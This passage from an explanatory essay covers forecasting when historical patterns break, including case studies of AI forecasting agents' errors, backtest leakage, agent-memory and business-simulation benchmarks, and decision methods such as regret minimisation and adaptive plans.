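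The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that sceptics can attribute the results to easy questions and a calm period. Tetlock's larger study was less encouraging, as experts struggled to do better than simple extrapolation when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy over one to five years.

Poast also objects to the form of the questions. He argues that a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions, so a yes or no answer misses much of what the expert knows. His example is political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and the major powers of Western and Central Europe didn't go back to war with one another. Poast therefore considers the forecast quite accurate, but that is too generous, because its condition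 was never met and so it wasn't tested. Stating the condition still helps readers see when the forecast no longer applies.

### How leaders use historical analogies

Political leaders often reason from one vivid precedent instead of a base rate. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May describe how US officials in 1976 compared a new strain of swine flu with the pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Neustadt and May recommend separating what is known about the present from what is unclear or presumed, and listing how the past case is similar and how it differs. They also recommend asking in advance what new evidence would change the decision. Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's vaccine committee, asked this in 1976 but didn't get a good answer.

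Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the US decision to send large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Officials drew heavily on the Korean War, which they took to show that the US could stop a communist advance if it avoided provoking China. George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected that South Vietnam, unlike wartime South Korea, lacked a stable government, and thought France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a closer match. Khong found that leaders tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence. In *Thinking Historically* (2025), Francis Gavin argues that history is more useful for improving the questions leaders ask than for giving them lessons to apply.

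These checks are sensible and take little effort, but we can't tell from case studies how much they improve decisions. We also hear more about analogies that led to disaster than about those that worked.

### An AI agent that noticed the change and ignored it

AI agents can make the same mistake as Johnson's advisers, and their written notes show how. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes three forecasts by an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6.

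In the first case, the agent had to estimate the chance that the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The EU had amended them in February, April, July and September. The agent put the chance of another amendment at 95% both times FutureSearch ran it. The next amendment didn't come until March 2026.

The earlier amendments led up to a deadline in mid-October, and the September package was a comprehensive overhaul designed to meet it. After that, the EU had no pressing reason to act again before the new year. The agent had found all this, and its notes described the package as "potentially reducing the immediate need for further action". But it concluded that a pause of several months would contradict the established pattern.

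The forecast was too confident even if the pattern had still held. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. The EU had amended the sanctions in three quarters out of three, so the rule gives

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

It would take 18 unbroken quarters to reach 95%. Treating the four amendments instead as random events spread over the year so far gives about a 66% chance of at least one more in the remaining 11 weeks, although their regular spacing is a reason to go somewhat higher.

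The agent also had reason to doubt that the pattern still held. Suppose it had assigned a 70% chance that the September package had removed the need for more amendments, a 10% chance of another amendment if so, and an 80% chance if not. Its forecast would have been 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%.

| Forecast | How the forecaster treats the pattern | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Almost certain to continue | 0.90 |
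| 80% | Continues, but the record is short | 0.64 |
| 31% | Has probably ended | 0.10 |

Most of the avoidable error therefore came from ignoring what had caused the pattern, and a smaller part from reading too much into three quarters.

The second case was about whether Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% of its value against the dollar between 15 October and the end of the year. The peso had moved 6.5% in five days, and the agent put the probability at 85%. The agent noted that an election was six days away and that the incumbent was leading, which would normally strengthen the currency. The election went as expected, the peso rose roughly 10% the next day, and it ended the year down about 5%.

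In the third case, the agent gave only a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election had done so since 2001. The final count was 2.2 million. The earlier elections hadn't been competitive, but in 2025 turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections, and an independent candidate was appealing to the roughly 1.4 million voters who couldn't vote in the primary.

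The agent used too little history to forecast the Argentine peso, although FutureSearch presents all three cases as excessive faith in history. The agent relied on only five days of trading, whereas the 24 years of elections it used for New York went back too far. In both cases, it projected a trend without considering whether the cause would last.

### How often does this happen?

The cases in the FutureSearch article came from a review of failed forecasts. The article reports that this error came up more often than its opposite, but gives no count. A collection of failures can't show whether an agent trusts patterns too much. If 90 out of 100 patterns continue, a forecaster who gives each of them a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09, but the ten exceptions will each score 0.81 and look like blunders. A forecaster who always said 50% would avoid those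 blunders but average 0.25, which is much worse.

For *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had expert human forecasters review 130 of the agent's forecasts on BTF-2, a dataset of 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. These were the forecasts with the worst scores and those that fell furthest behind a stronger agent built by FutureSearch. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of them. One type of error was extrapolating too strictly from a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. The paper gives no separate count for this type, so it accounts for at most 24 of 130 forecasts picked for being bad, and nobody reviewed the other 1,287.

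The agent's probabilities were fairly well calibrated overall, typically within about 7 percentage points of how often the events happened. This is evidence against a severe general bias, but the agent could still trust patterns too much and offset that error elsewhere.

Liptay and colleagues describe two more cases. In one, Brazil's lower house had scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill several times in 2025 but never held it. The agent gave a 30% chance that the house would pass the bill by the end of the year. But Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, COP30, and its government wanted an achievement to present there. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened. The agent had run 17 searches about the bill's number and procedural status, and none about the summit. In a second run, it found out about the summit but still gave only a 35% chance.

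The other case shows that precedents can conflict. A Nigerian university union had begun a two-week warning strike, and the agent gave a 72% chance of a new national strike, partly because recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. The stronger agent, which had looked at more of the history, gave 30% because the union usually allowed the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and because universities close for Christmas. No new strike took place.

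An AI analysis of the written explanations supports this reading. It ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each explanation. Comparison with similar cases was in the top three about as often for the stronger agent (39% of explanations) as for the Opus agent (34%). The difference was larger for considering how the forecast might turn out wrong, which was in the top three in 38% of the stronger agent's explanations and 10% of the Opus agent's. However, FutureSearch had designed a structure for the stronger agent's explanations, so part of the difference may be in what the agent wrote down rather than how it reached its forecast.

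### Too much weight on the news, or too little

AI forecasters also make the opposite error, abandoning a precedent that still applies. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four language models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without research and then with up to ten news excerpts. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without the news, a model cited precedent and answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence. The rise didn't happen. In another case, a model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day, then reversed its forecast after reading about record highs.

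These examples are selected too, and the full results are mixed. The news made all four models more accurate on finance questions, which include the S&P example, but made their probabilities worse on entertainment. GPT-5, one of the newer models in the test, had better Brier scores with the news in five of six subject areas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had worse scores in four. With only 25 questions per subject, a few answers can change these results. Still, they suggest that some models could already make good use of recent news in 2025.

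There is also evidence that models change their forecasts too little when they receive new evidence. In EvolveCast, a test cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), models usually revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently. The paper's own study gave models only the news available at each of 11 turning points in the first days of the 2026 war in the Middle East. The models at first expected the conflict to be contained quickly, then moved toward predicting a long one. They reasoned more reliably about the economy and supplies than about political signals.

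These findings may be compatible. A model that sees a question for the first time may give too much weight to whatever is most prominent in the text, such as a regular series of dates or a run of dramatic headlines. If the text includes an earlier forecast, the model may anchor on that. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the same model can rely too much on the past for one question and dismiss it too quickly for another. If it is right, telling a model to trust history more, or less, on every question would improve some forecasts and worsen others.

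### Does it help to start from base rates?

Experienced human forecasters often begin with a base rate and adjust it for the case at hand. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models to do this would improve their forecasts. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 prompts. One prompt told the model to first give the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust from there.

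This lowered the average Brier score by 0.011, from a little over 0.2. The improvement could easily be chance, given how many prompts the researchers tried. In a simpler analysis, the improvement was 0.016 and statistically significant, but that analysis ignored that forecasts on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model explicitly updates a starting probability, worsened the score by 0.030. It also pushed forecasts further from 50%, so the models may have become more confident without gaining information. A second study combined several prompts and added two models trained to reason at length, but no combination reliably helped.

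The test gives little evidence about patterns that have ended. Many of its questions were about small changes over a short time, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher a week later. Asking a model how often something has happened also doesn't prompt it to check whether the cause is still there. The agent in the Iran case had already found the base rate, so asking for it wouldn't have helped.

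More recent models don't clearly benefit from general advice either. The Opus 4.6 agent in BTF-2 scored 0.131 with or without a long prompt containing forecasting tips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.141 to 0.129 with the long prompt, but it used research it hadn't gathered itself. For comparison, Liptay and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training in good forecasting habits, including the use of comparison classes, made people 6–12% more accurate.

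Models that can't look anything up forecast only slightly better than a base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 prediction-market questions with no other information. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while assigning every question the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. A model's stored knowledge stops updating when its training ends, so without research it may be unable to detect that a pattern no longer holds.

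### Why backtests can mislead

To avoid waiting months for answers, researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. But the model may already have information about the outcome. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the information a model receives, such as search results, from leakage through its training data.

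Leakage is especially harmful when testing whether a model can recognise that a pattern has ended. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to pretend it is 2007 and assess the risk of a banking crisis. The model's training data includes thousands of accounts of why the calm years before 2008 were misleading. It can dismiss those years as a guide simply by recalling these accounts, which would look like excellent judgement. Telling the model to forget doesn't solve the problem. Li, Li and Zhou cite research showing that models told to "pretend not to know" behave differently from models that lack the knowledge.

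Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give examples of subtler problems:

- **The question gives the answer away.** Someone in 2025 who tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 must already know the outcome. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had flaws of this kind.
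- **Search engines leak the future.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.
- **Training cutoffs are unreliable.** A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 seemed to know about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November, once the researchers told it that its cutoff was later.
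- **Models can copy people.** Many questions come from forecasting websites, so a model may find the human forecasts and repeat them.

Even careful studies can test models on events covered by their training data. Li, Li and Cong treated events after June 2025 as unknown to all four Claude models, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data as running to January 2026. Its small lead over the base rate may therefore come partly from remembering the events. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, which has the same cutoff, seemed to use knowledge of later events when answering their questions about late 2025.

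One remedy is to store web pages when the questions are written and let agents search only those pages, as BTF-2 does. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest that also blocks prediction-market websites so that agents can't copy the odds. Claude Opus 5's training ran to May 2026, and the questions in FutureSearch's newest dataset, BTF-3, date from April and May, so FutureSearch checked whether the model had an unfair advantage. The model failed to name the winners of well-known events that May, and its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. FutureSearch found no sign that the model knew the answers, but couldn't rule out that fresher knowledge of the news had helped its research.

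Even with these remedies, researchers can't repeat Tetlock's 25-year test with today's models, because recent training text includes outcomes such as Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. A fair test would need either a model trained only on text from before 1997 or new forecasts that couldn't be scored until the 2050s.

### AI against the best human forecasters

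Live tournaments avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. For several years, the best humans won them. In *FutureEval*, a tournament series run by the forecasting website Metaculus, 173 AI systems answered 297 questions between January and April 2026. A team of professional forecasters answered about a third of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the AI systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that the professionals beat the AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended the trend in Metaculus' data and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 by July, compared with 36 for the top professionals.

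ForecastBench, another live test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. An uninformed forecast scores 50 and a perfect one 100. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9. FutureSearch reports that the leading entry in the contest scored 69.5 by November. ForecastBench recalculates scores as questions resolve, so figures from different months aren't strictly comparable, but the gap would have halved if the superforecasters' score hadn't changed.

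People and AI systems compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup. An AI called Laertes finished first in the summer standings that FutureSearch published.

Luck can decide a contest of fifty questions, so one win doesn't prove that AI is now better. Astral Codex Ten had guessed that AI was slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere, but a human led the summer finance contest. The best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good at questions of this kind, and which of them comes first varies by contest.

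Nearly all these questions resolve within weeks or months, and many belong to a long series of similar events, such as elections, prices and votes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well forecasters do over decades, where the relevant past is hardest to identify. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. This agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because all three may be relying on the same precedent. One of the first reasons in the 7% forecast was that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. The forecast also described halving colds as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Its accuracy depends heavily on whether that acceleration happens, which can't be inferred from the history of failed vaccines.

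## Do AI agents drop lessons that no longer hold?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result, sometimes thousands of times. An agent that runs a shop or a software project keeps using what it learned earlier in the job, whereas a forecaster can answer a question and move on. Some of the agent's lessons stop being true during the job, usually without any announcement, and it has to adapt before anyone retrains the model.

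### Where an agent keeps its past

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, distinguish memory inside the model, such as its trained weights, from memory outside it, such as text records that the agent can search. The agent also has a context, the text that the model reads when it chooses its next action. Each goes out of date in its own way:

| Where | What it holds | How it goes out of date | What can correct it |
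|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | General knowledge up to a cut-off date | The world changes after the cut-off | Retraining, or newer information in the context |
| Context | Instructions, actions and results from the current task | Conditions change during the task | Newer results, or removing the old ones |
| Written memories | Records, facts and rules from earlier tasks | Conditions change between tasks | Rewriting, narrowing or deleting the entry |

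Correcting a lesson in an agent's context, its notes or its model's weights doesn't correct it in the other two. Suppose a supplier changes its order form. The agent may work out the new form from the error messages in its context and place today's order, but tomorrow it will start again from the old instructions in its notes. Retraining the model wouldn't fix the notes either.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, consider written summaries especially risky because they turn many observations into advice that sounds just as authoritative after it stops being correct. For example, "Order from supplier B" may summarize fifty deliveries, but it doesn't show when they took place or whether supplier B was chosen for its prices.

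An agent with many memories also needs to choose which ones to read. If it chooses those most similar to the present situation, they may come from a different regime. If it chooses those with the best results, it may revive a strategy that has stopped working, much as outdated replay records can mislead the upper level of a robot's control system. If it chooses the newest, it will miss memories from an old regime that has returned.

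When an agent makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell which memory caused it. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the card game *Slay the Spire 2* with separate layers of memory for the game's rules, summaries of past games, and strategic guides. They can update the rules when the developers change them, and switch off other layers to see how the agent plays without them. The agent won three games out of ten without stored memories and six out of ten with the strategic guides, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding summaries of past games made no difference. The game mixes tactics with strategy, but a typical run lasts only about 80 minutes.

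### What would show real adaptation

In-context reinforcement learning is a model's ability to improve from experience in its context while its weights stay fixed. Run and Ding argue that a good average score isn't enough to show that an agent can do this when conditions change. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 tasks before a change and 20 after it. One succeeds 18 times before and 10 times after, while the other succeeds 14 times in each period. Both average 70%, but only the first did worse after the change.

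For large models, they want researchers to show that behaviour changes after the shift without retraining, to compare several kinds of memory, and to expose any reliance on outdated memories. Researchers can expose this reliance by testing an agent with valid memories and then again with outdated ones mixed in. The drop in its score measures how much the outdated memories mislead it. An agent that ignores its memories would also show no drop, so researchers need to test it with no memory as well.

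A good test should also bring back an old regime, to catch agents that recover from a break only by forgetting everything before it.

Run and Ding doubt that models will learn to drop outdated lessons reliably through scale alone. If old evidence stays valid in every training example, training never rewards a model for abandoning it.

### New surroundings, same rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden rules that sometimes contradict common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Players get five or ten attempts at each game and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. Eleven models played every game in three separate trials, and 21 to 30 college students played each game.

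The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eleven models in the main comparison. The older Claude Opus 5 reached 81.8 in Claude Code, a harness made for Claude models. But the human figure is the best of more than 20 players, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. The top five students averaged 75.1, below Opus 5.5, so the test doesn't show that people in general learn these games better.

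The students and agents differed more clearly in how they searched. The top three students in each game varied their actions more from one attempt to the next than the agents did. After a lower-scoring attempt, these students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. This comparison also favours the students, because the researchers picked them for their high peak scores, and so partly for experiments that had succeeded. But the game logs contain clear cases of agents giving up too early. In one run of a game about making gems, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating recipes it already had.

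Written rules can make this worse. In another run of the gem game, after a single combination failed, the memory software added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule was based on one failure. With the model Kimi K3, keeping full records gave a higher peak score (63.3) than any of four methods that turned experience into lessons or procedures (56.1 to 62.4). With Opus 5, however, two of those methods beat full records. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the observations behind it, so an agent could use the rule and still check it.

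In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the points agents gained per attempt in these games with the points they gained when the same version came up every time. All the agents in the table used the same harness.

| Model | Same version each time | New version each time |
|---|---|---|
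| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Six of the seven learned more slowly when the surroundings changed, and three of those learned about half as fast. Some had remembered what worked but not why, so they chose, for example, the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. In the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

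In the terms of the first section, P(X) had changed but P(Y | X) hadn't, so all the old experience was still valid. An agent that drops its lessons whenever things look different would do badly here.

### When a rule changes

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, tested the opposite case, in which things look the same but a rule has changed. Their system stores what it learns as claims that later observations can refute:

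1. When a result differs from the model's prediction, the system writes down a possible explanation in the form "if C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows".
2. It tests the claim in later tasks or through an experiment. In most of the tests, a claim can guide actions only after it has held for at least two different sets of objects in at least two separate episodes.
3. If an observation contradicts the rule, the system narrows it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule can no longer guide actions but stays on file.
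4. If repeated contradictions leave the rule with no support, the system retires it.

In one test, an agent had 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matched the door but never worked, the blue one worked for the first 20 episodes, and the green one worked for the next 20. Nobody told the agent about the switch.

Two harder versions added a permanent rule that the model didn't expect. In one, the agent could lift the box only after closing the door behind it and emptying its hands. In the other, the key unlocked the door but didn't open it, and the agent had to open it with empty hands. The table shows success rates for agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, before and after the switch.

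| Version | No learned rules | WorldEvolver, an earlier memory method | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |
| Door must be closed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door needs two steps | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |

The other agents rarely solved the harder versions even before the switch, so their near-zero scores don't show that they kept relying on the blue key. EvoBelief's own recovery is stronger evidence. Its success in the closed-door version rose after the switch, probably because only the rule about the key had changed and the agent could keep what it had learned about the door and the box. The researchers had used the layouts for the two harder versions while building the system, but success also rose on new layouts, from 63% to 76%.

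In one traced case, the old rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system retired it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 and had confirmed a new rule by episode 26. Six episodes is fast in a game, but the same adjustment would take six years for someone who makes one comparable decision a year.

The agent also relied on deliberate experiments. Without them, success fell below 1%, because the agent never gathered enough evidence to trust the rules it needed. A company usually can't try three strategies in a row to see which one works. In the agent's world, the same action in the same situation always had the same result, so a few contradictions were enough for the agent to drop a rule. Wang and colleagues expect that settings with more chance would need statistical tests, which would take longer.

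Dropping a rule too quickly can also do harm. In a simulated plant laboratory, an early version of the system worked out which nutrients made seeds grow, then dropped a correct rule because nothing had grown. It hadn't accounted for growth also requiring a seed in the soil. That version completed none of its six tasks. The researchers then changed the system to count a lack of growth as evidence only after the agent had planted a seed, added nutrients and waited. A business can make the same mistake when it abandons a strategy that nobody fully carried out.

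### When one outdated fact casts doubt on others

A personal assistant may remember a user's address, gym, commute and allergies. If the address turns out to be wrong, the user has probably moved, so the gym and the commute are now doubtful too, but not the allergies.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user has moved. If they have, each local fact has a 90% chance of being outdated. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance of being outdated for some other reason. At first, each fact has about a 9% chance of being outdated. After the assistant finds one outdated fact, the chance for each of the others rises to 46%, and after two, to 85%. If the facts could change only independently, finding one outdated fact would not change the chance for the others.

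*RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small program that decides whether an agent should use a stored fact. After each answer, the program compares how well the agent did with the fact and without it. By default, it follows the latest result for that fact. It switches to the last 32 results pooled across all facts if following them would have led to better answers over the last eight results.

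The researchers tested the program with GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model on questions about stored facts that changed without notice. When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, the program was 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the better kind alone. Across all questions, the gain was only about two points. Which kind worked better alone depended on the order of the questions and the timing of the changes, so a designer couldn't have picked the better one in advance.

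The gain was much larger when groups of facts went out of date together. The program was right in 94.2% of cases where the two kinds of evidence disagreed, compared with 66.3% for a simpler rule that used pooled results only when a fact had no clear result of its own. The simpler rule still treated a fact as reliable if it had worked the last time, even when many related facts had just failed.

Slow feedback removed this advantage. With 16 facts and feedback by the next question, the program beat the better single approach by 5.8 points on disagreements. It was 1.2 points worse when feedback took eight questions and 24.4 points worse when it took 96. By default, the program doesn't use facts that have no results yet, which is most of them when feedback is slow. A version that used pooled results for those facts was still 6.2 points ahead at the longest delay. This matters for strategy because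 feedback is usually slow, and evidence from related decisions may arrive years before a decision's own outcome.

Kang and colleagues removed dates from the conversations so that the models couldn't just pick the newest fact, but many real assistants would have those dates. The program also decides only whether to withhold a fact, so the agent still has to find out what replaced it.

### Running a business while conditions change

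The games with hidden rules, the locked door and the stored facts all involve short tasks and fairly quick feedback, so they test tactics. Business simulations are closer to strategy, because the agent must combine many decisions over months or years and may see the results much later. They still differ from public policy, because the designers set the goal in advance.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Each week, the model could change prices, advertising, research and much else. Customers' preferences drifted, the economy went through cycles, and competitors raised the quality that customers expected. The model had to infer these changes from evidence such as cancellations and social media posts.

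Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with, and none did so consistently over three runs. A conventional program that followed fixed rules did better than every model, so the market was survivable, although whoever wrote the rules may have known more about how the market worked than the models did. The test predates models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

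The agents differed in how long they kept adapting. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers than Fable 5, but became passive once it had built up some cash, and partway through the simulation it had no customers left. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run and kept a smaller customer base throughout. The strongest agents wrote code to forecast changes in cancellations, so they were at least looking for shifts. But we can't tell from a final cash balance how many days an agent took to notice a shift, and a company can also lose customers through bad pricing in a stable market.

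*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer simulation in which eleven models managed a company's finances for up to 132 months. The economy went through expansion and recession. A run ended if the company ran out of cash, and only 16% of runs survived. A survival rate, like a final cash balance, doesn't measure how quickly the agents noticed that conditions had changed.

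Even an agent that noticed a recession immediately might not have saved its company. Each month, an agent could update its accounts, ask for funding or do nothing, so updating the accounts to get an accurate picture of the company used up a month in which it could have raised money. A funding request could fail, depending partly on market conditions, and the money from a successful one took one to six months to arrive. Agents therefore needed to prepare while conditions were still good.

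Every run used the same economic history, which the researchers based on real data with the dates removed so that models couldn't recognise it. The low survival rate was therefore measured on a single sequence of good and bad periods, even though many models were tested. Larger models weren't reliably better, and one with 9 billion parameters clearly beat a related one with 397 billion.

Agents can improve over a long simulation when the pattern they are learning stays the same. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a year-long simulation of online shops, suppliers negotiate according to a fixed program, and the model Qwen3.8-Max-Preview got increasingly lower prices from them with repeated orders. Rivals that adapt are harder to learn from. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight AI-run companies operated in the same market for 500 days, and most of the agents lost money on average.

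A business can also suffer if its agent changes course too often. *RetailBench* (2026) lists the lack of a consistent long-term policy as one of three recurring failures among agents running a simulated shop. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested how five models reallocated a company's resources after four advisers gave conflicting advice. Sticking to the earlier course could help when the situation was ambiguous but hurt when it had reversed. The models that engaged most with the advice tended to choose moderate actions, which may not be enough when a company needs to turn around.

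## How should long-horizon decisions be made when the relevant past is unclear?

A decision may be due before anyone can tell which past applies. Suppose the grocery retailer has sites for forty large shops and must choose a plan for the next ten years. The sixty openings before the discounter arrived suggest that large shops will do well, but the short record since then suggests that shoppers are abandoning large shops for home delivery. The board thinks there is a 60% chance that the old pattern still holds.

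The retailer has four plans. The last is a trial in which it builds five shops, pays to keep the other sites available, and decides after three years whether to build the rest or switch to delivery. The table gives each plan's ten-year profit in millions of pounds. A plan's regret is how much less it earns than the better of the first two plans.

| Plan | Old pattern holds | Old pattern has ended | Average | Largest regret |
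|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build forty large shops | 80 | −120 | 0 | 160 |
| Switch to home delivery | 0 | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| Spend half on each | 40 | −40 | 8 | 80 |
| Build five, decide in three years | 60 | 20 | 44 | 20 |

**Picking the likelier reading** means building all forty shops, which earns nothing on average, while the trial earns £44 million. The rule ignores how much the retailer would lose if the likelier reading were wrong. In this case, it still leads to the best plan if the board is at least 87.5% sure that the old pattern holds or at least 75% sure that it has ended.

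**Averaging the readings** means weighting each plan's results by the probabilities, which favours the trial. If the probabilities are right, no other rule does better on average, but they may be little more than guesses. Without the trial, the board should prefer delivery at 60% and large shops at 70%, and four recent openings are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

**Minimising the largest regret** requires no probabilities, and it also favours the trial. But it can be too cautious when the evidence is good. If the board were 95% sure of the old pattern, the trial would earn £12 million less on average than building all forty shops. The choice can also depend on plans that nobody wants. Suppose a director proposes buying a delivery company, which would earn £200 million if the old pattern has ended and lose £300 million if it holds. With this option included, the largest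 regret is £180 million for the trial and £160 million for delivery, so the board would switch to delivery even though it doesn't intend to buy the company.

**Taking a reversible first step** looks best in the table partly because the figures assume that the review in three years is always right. If the review is wrong a quarter of the time, the trial earns no more on average than delivery. Yearly profits vary between new shops by about £200,000. If the two readings predict average profits £200,000 apart, and the board sets its threshold halfway between them, the review of five shops will be wrong about 13% of the time. If the predictions are only £100,000 apart, it will be wrong 29% of the time, and the trial will earn less on average than delivery. The real error rates would be higher, because a recession in the third year would hurt all five shops at once.

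Waiting costs £20 million in this example. If rivals would take the best customers in the meantime and push that cost above £48 million, the retailer should switch to delivery immediately, even if a review would be perfect.

### Averaging forecasts across windows

Averaging can also mean combining forecasts instead of weighing plans. A forecaster who doesn't know how far back to look can make one forecast from each of several look-back windows and take the mean. For two forecasts,

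squared error of the mean = average of the two squared errors − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

so the mean is never worse than the two forecasts are on average. If one window predicts a profit of £500,000 per shop, another predicts £300,000 and the actual figure is £420,000, the two forecasts are off by £80,000 and £120,000, but their mean is off by only £20,000. If the actual figure is £300,000, the mean is off by £100,000, and the forecaster would have done better with the second window alone.

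The robust weights and the change-point method described earlier both average over possible break dates or regime ages. Averaging works well for quantities like sales, but it can be a poor guide to action when two readings of the past recommend opposite plans, because the averaged forecast may describe a future that neither reading predicts. The retailer that spends half its money on each plan does worse on average than one that only switches to delivery.

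### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed at the US research organisation RAND, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when a single best estimate of the future would be misleading. As Scientia (2018) describes it, analysts run the plan through a model many times under different assumptions, then look for what distinguishes the futures in which it fails from those in which it meets its goals. Decision-makers use the weaknesses this reveals to improve the plan, and choose one that does well across the widest range of futures.

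For the retailer, the result might be that forty large shops lose money whenever the discounter takes more than 15% of their customers and a home delivery costs less than £4. The board can investigate those two numbers directly, which is easier than deciding whether the market of eight years ago is still relevant.

The method can also show which disagreements matter. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, suggests finding out which differences of opinion change the ranking of the options. If one director puts the chance that the old pattern holds at 30% and another at 80%, the trial still has the highest average for both, so their disagreement about the past doesn't change which option ranks first.

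### Adaptive plans and their triggers

An adaptive plan specifies a first step, the options to keep open, and the signals for changing course. England's Environment Agency has one for the tidal Thames, which could flood London. Every five years the agency checks indicators such as the condition of flood defences and the number of homes, and every ten years it updates the plan, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

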